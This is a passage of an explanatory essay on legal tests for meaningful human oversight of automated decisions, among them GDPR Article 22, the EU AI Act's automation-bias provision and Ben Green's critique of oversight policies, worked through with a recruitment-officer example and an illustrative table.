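Suppose a company uses an AI system to score job applications and suggest which to reject. A trained recruitment officer has two minutes for each file and can override any suggestion without asking a manager. The officer handles 210 files in a seven-hour day. If a proper check takes ten minutes on average, as in the earlier example of an official, the officer could fully check only 42 of them. The table shows how each test might apply, assuming for comparison that the company is subject to all of them.

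| Test | What matters most | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority, competence and attention to all the relevant data | The officer has authority but can't consider the data in most files, so most rejections are probably automated |
| Dutch guidance | Working conditions that allow a real assessment | Too little time |
| EDPS checklist | Workload limits, inserted anomalies, authority to halt the system | The override power meets one item, but the workload is unrealistic |
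| UK Act | Meaningful human involvement | Probably absent, but the company may automate if it provides the safeguards |
| California rules | Analysis of the output and other relevant information | Probably not met, so the rules on notice, explanation and opting out apply |
| AI Act | Competence, training, authority and support | High-risk with or without the officer, and the support looks inadequate |

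These are judgements, because none of the tests specifies a number of minutes. Two minutes may be plenty if the reviewer only has to check a scanned licence to see whether an applicant for a driving job holds one, but it is too little to decide whether the system has undervalued ten years of unusual experience.

The answer also depends on whether two minutes is a limit or an average. If it is an average, the officer can spend one minute reading each suggestion, which takes half the day, and use the other 210 minutes to check about 23 files fully, at nine more minutes each. If the officer chooses those files well, this could catch many of the system's errors.

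But Article 22 gives each applicant a right. Reviewing 23 files thoroughly adds no human judgement to the other 187. Checking a well-chosen sample may be the best use of the officer's time and still leave most of the decisions automated in law.

The company would do better to accept this than to describe all 210 decisions as human. The 2018 guidelines recognise that an employer with an exceptionally large number of applications may need to automate the first sift. The company could rely on the contract exception for the 187, tell those applicants that a system made the decision, and give anyone who objects a proper review. It would avoid these duties by calling the decisions human. For 50,000 applications a year, two-minute reviews take about 1,670 hours, roughly one person's working year, while ten-minute reviews take about 8,330. A rule that exempts human decisions therefore gives employers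 a financial reason to hire one officer instead of five, unless regulators examine what the officer does.

### Legislating against a bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 of the AI Act, which names automation bias, is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other cognitive bias. The European Parliament had earlier warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgement, and that putting a person in the loop was not always a feasible corrective. This warning does not appear in the introduction to the final Act.

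Some critics object to how the EU AI Act assigns responsibility for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias, but research traces it partly to tiredness, workload, training and accountability, which the deployer controls. The critics argue that deployers should have a similar duty for the causes they control. They base this on Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary" competence and support. The article never mentions automation bias, however, so a court might disagree.

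Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy for it. A provider could treat the awareness requirement as a duty to put a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier want courts to read it as requiring measures that work, since Article 14 calls for effective oversight. The trial in Pakistan supports this reading, because flawed advice misled physicians despite their training. A shorter shift can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

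A breach would be hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind and it is rarely possible to tell from one bad decision that bias caused it. Suppose recruitment officers wrongly reject 10% of good applicants when they work alone and 20% when the system suggests rejection. If the suggestion never prevents a wrongful rejection, half of the applicants wrongly rejected with the system would have been rejected anyway, so an applicant who sues has only an even chance of having been rejected because of the suggestion.

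Recreating the working conditions in an experiment would give better evidence but usually cost too much for a single lawsuit. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the conditions of review, including the time stamps on decisions. This approach seems workable for the two-minute officer, whose logs would show 210 decisions a day. It would be much harder to apply to an officer who spent eight minutes on each file and still followed the system's mistakes.

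Sometimes nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues in which a provider considers its hiring tool fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's and the tool fails the provider's test. One more woman would have made the rates equal, and the officer reviewing the list may reasonably attribute the gap to chance. European discrimination law has no such fixed threshold, so an officer who accepts the list has not clearly made an error, let alone a biased one.

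The Act's focus on one bias could also make supervisors too distrustful of AI. It does not mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. A provider worried about liability might design a system that encourages people to reject its output. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have accepted this risk to preserve human autonomy. The harm may be considerable, because a reviewer who needlessly overrides a good system can add more errors than they remove, and a wrongly rejected applicant is no better off for having been rejected by a person.

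They would like the technical standards to refer to current research, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be best, but because of the cost, they doubt that legislators will require this for every high-risk system. A large employer could afford at least a simple test that uses planted errors.

### Green's critique

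Ben Green makes a more basic objection to such laws, arguing that people are mostly unable to do what the laws expect of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require human input to be meaningful.

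If so, the policies may do harm as well as failing to help. A human reviewer makes a faulty or controversial system look safe enough to adopt. When it goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, much as in Elish's "moral crumple zone". Public debate also shifts from whether an agency should use the system to whether someone approved its output.

Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review this case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this as a move from human to institutional oversight.

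An agency could gather the evidence by testing staff on 1,000 past cases with known answers, under the working conditions it plans to use. The figures in this table are invented.

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 hours |
| Two-minute review | 12 | 7 | 45 | 33 hours |
| Ten-minute review | 35 | 5 | 20 | 167 hours |

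The two-minute reviews corrected 12 errors and introduced 7, a difference that chance could easily explain, so the agency would not have shown that they help. The ten-minute reviews clearly help, and they also take less time per net error removed (5.6 hours rather than 6.7). Under Green's proposal, the agency would have to pay for the longer reviews, find another arrangement, or defend using the system without claiming that people make it safe.

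Staff who know they are in a trial like this may be more careful than they will be after a year of correct suggestions, and a new version of the system may make different mistakes. An agency would therefore need to repeat the trial, and the EDPS likewise wants institutions to reconsider their oversight whenever they update a system. Public approval can become a formality too, especially if few people understand the evidence. The existing manual process would not have to pass any test, even though it may be slow, inconsistent or biased, so a fair comparison would include officials working alone.

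### The case for keeping the duty

Green's critique shows that an agency should not rely on a human oversight requirement as its main safeguard without evidence that it works. This is compatible with keeping the requirement. Without the requirement, an agency could save money by running the same faulty system with nobody checking.

The AI Act also avoids part of the problem that Green describes. A reviewer's approval does not exempt a high-risk system from the Act's requirements on accuracy, data quality or risk management, and Article 14 presents oversight as a way to deal with the risks that remain. The EDPS similarly calls oversight an important safeguard but no "silver bullet", and says that a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should not be used until it is fixed.

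A legal duty can also protect supervisors. Some staff fear their managers' reaction if they override a suggestion, as in Poland's employment offices. If a law requires the employer to give supervisors authority and support, these staff can cite that law, and so can a trade union or an inspector. An employer that must keep logs and name the people responsible for oversight also creates evidence that would not otherwise exist.

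Employers may gain too. McClune argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (2026) that the person in the loop needs a real job, and that oversight should cost a little at the start and save a great deal later. The Swedish screening trial shows that savings and good results are possible with people still reading every scan, but not that they are typical. The oversight duty will cost more than a little where each case needs ten minutes of judgement.

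People affected by a decision benefit from being able to ask someone to reconsider it, and reviewing only those requests takes much less time than checking every decision. If the recruitment officer's company rejects 160 of its 210 applicants and one in 20 of those rejected objects, the officer has eight files to look at again, which takes 80 minutes at ten minutes each. Applicants can also supply information that the system lacked, such as a qualification it misread.

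But applicants can object only if they suspect a mistake. A rejected applicant has no way of knowing that the system missed a page of their CV, so if the officer doesn't notice the error, the applicant usually won't either. A right to human review after the decision therefore can't replace checking before it.
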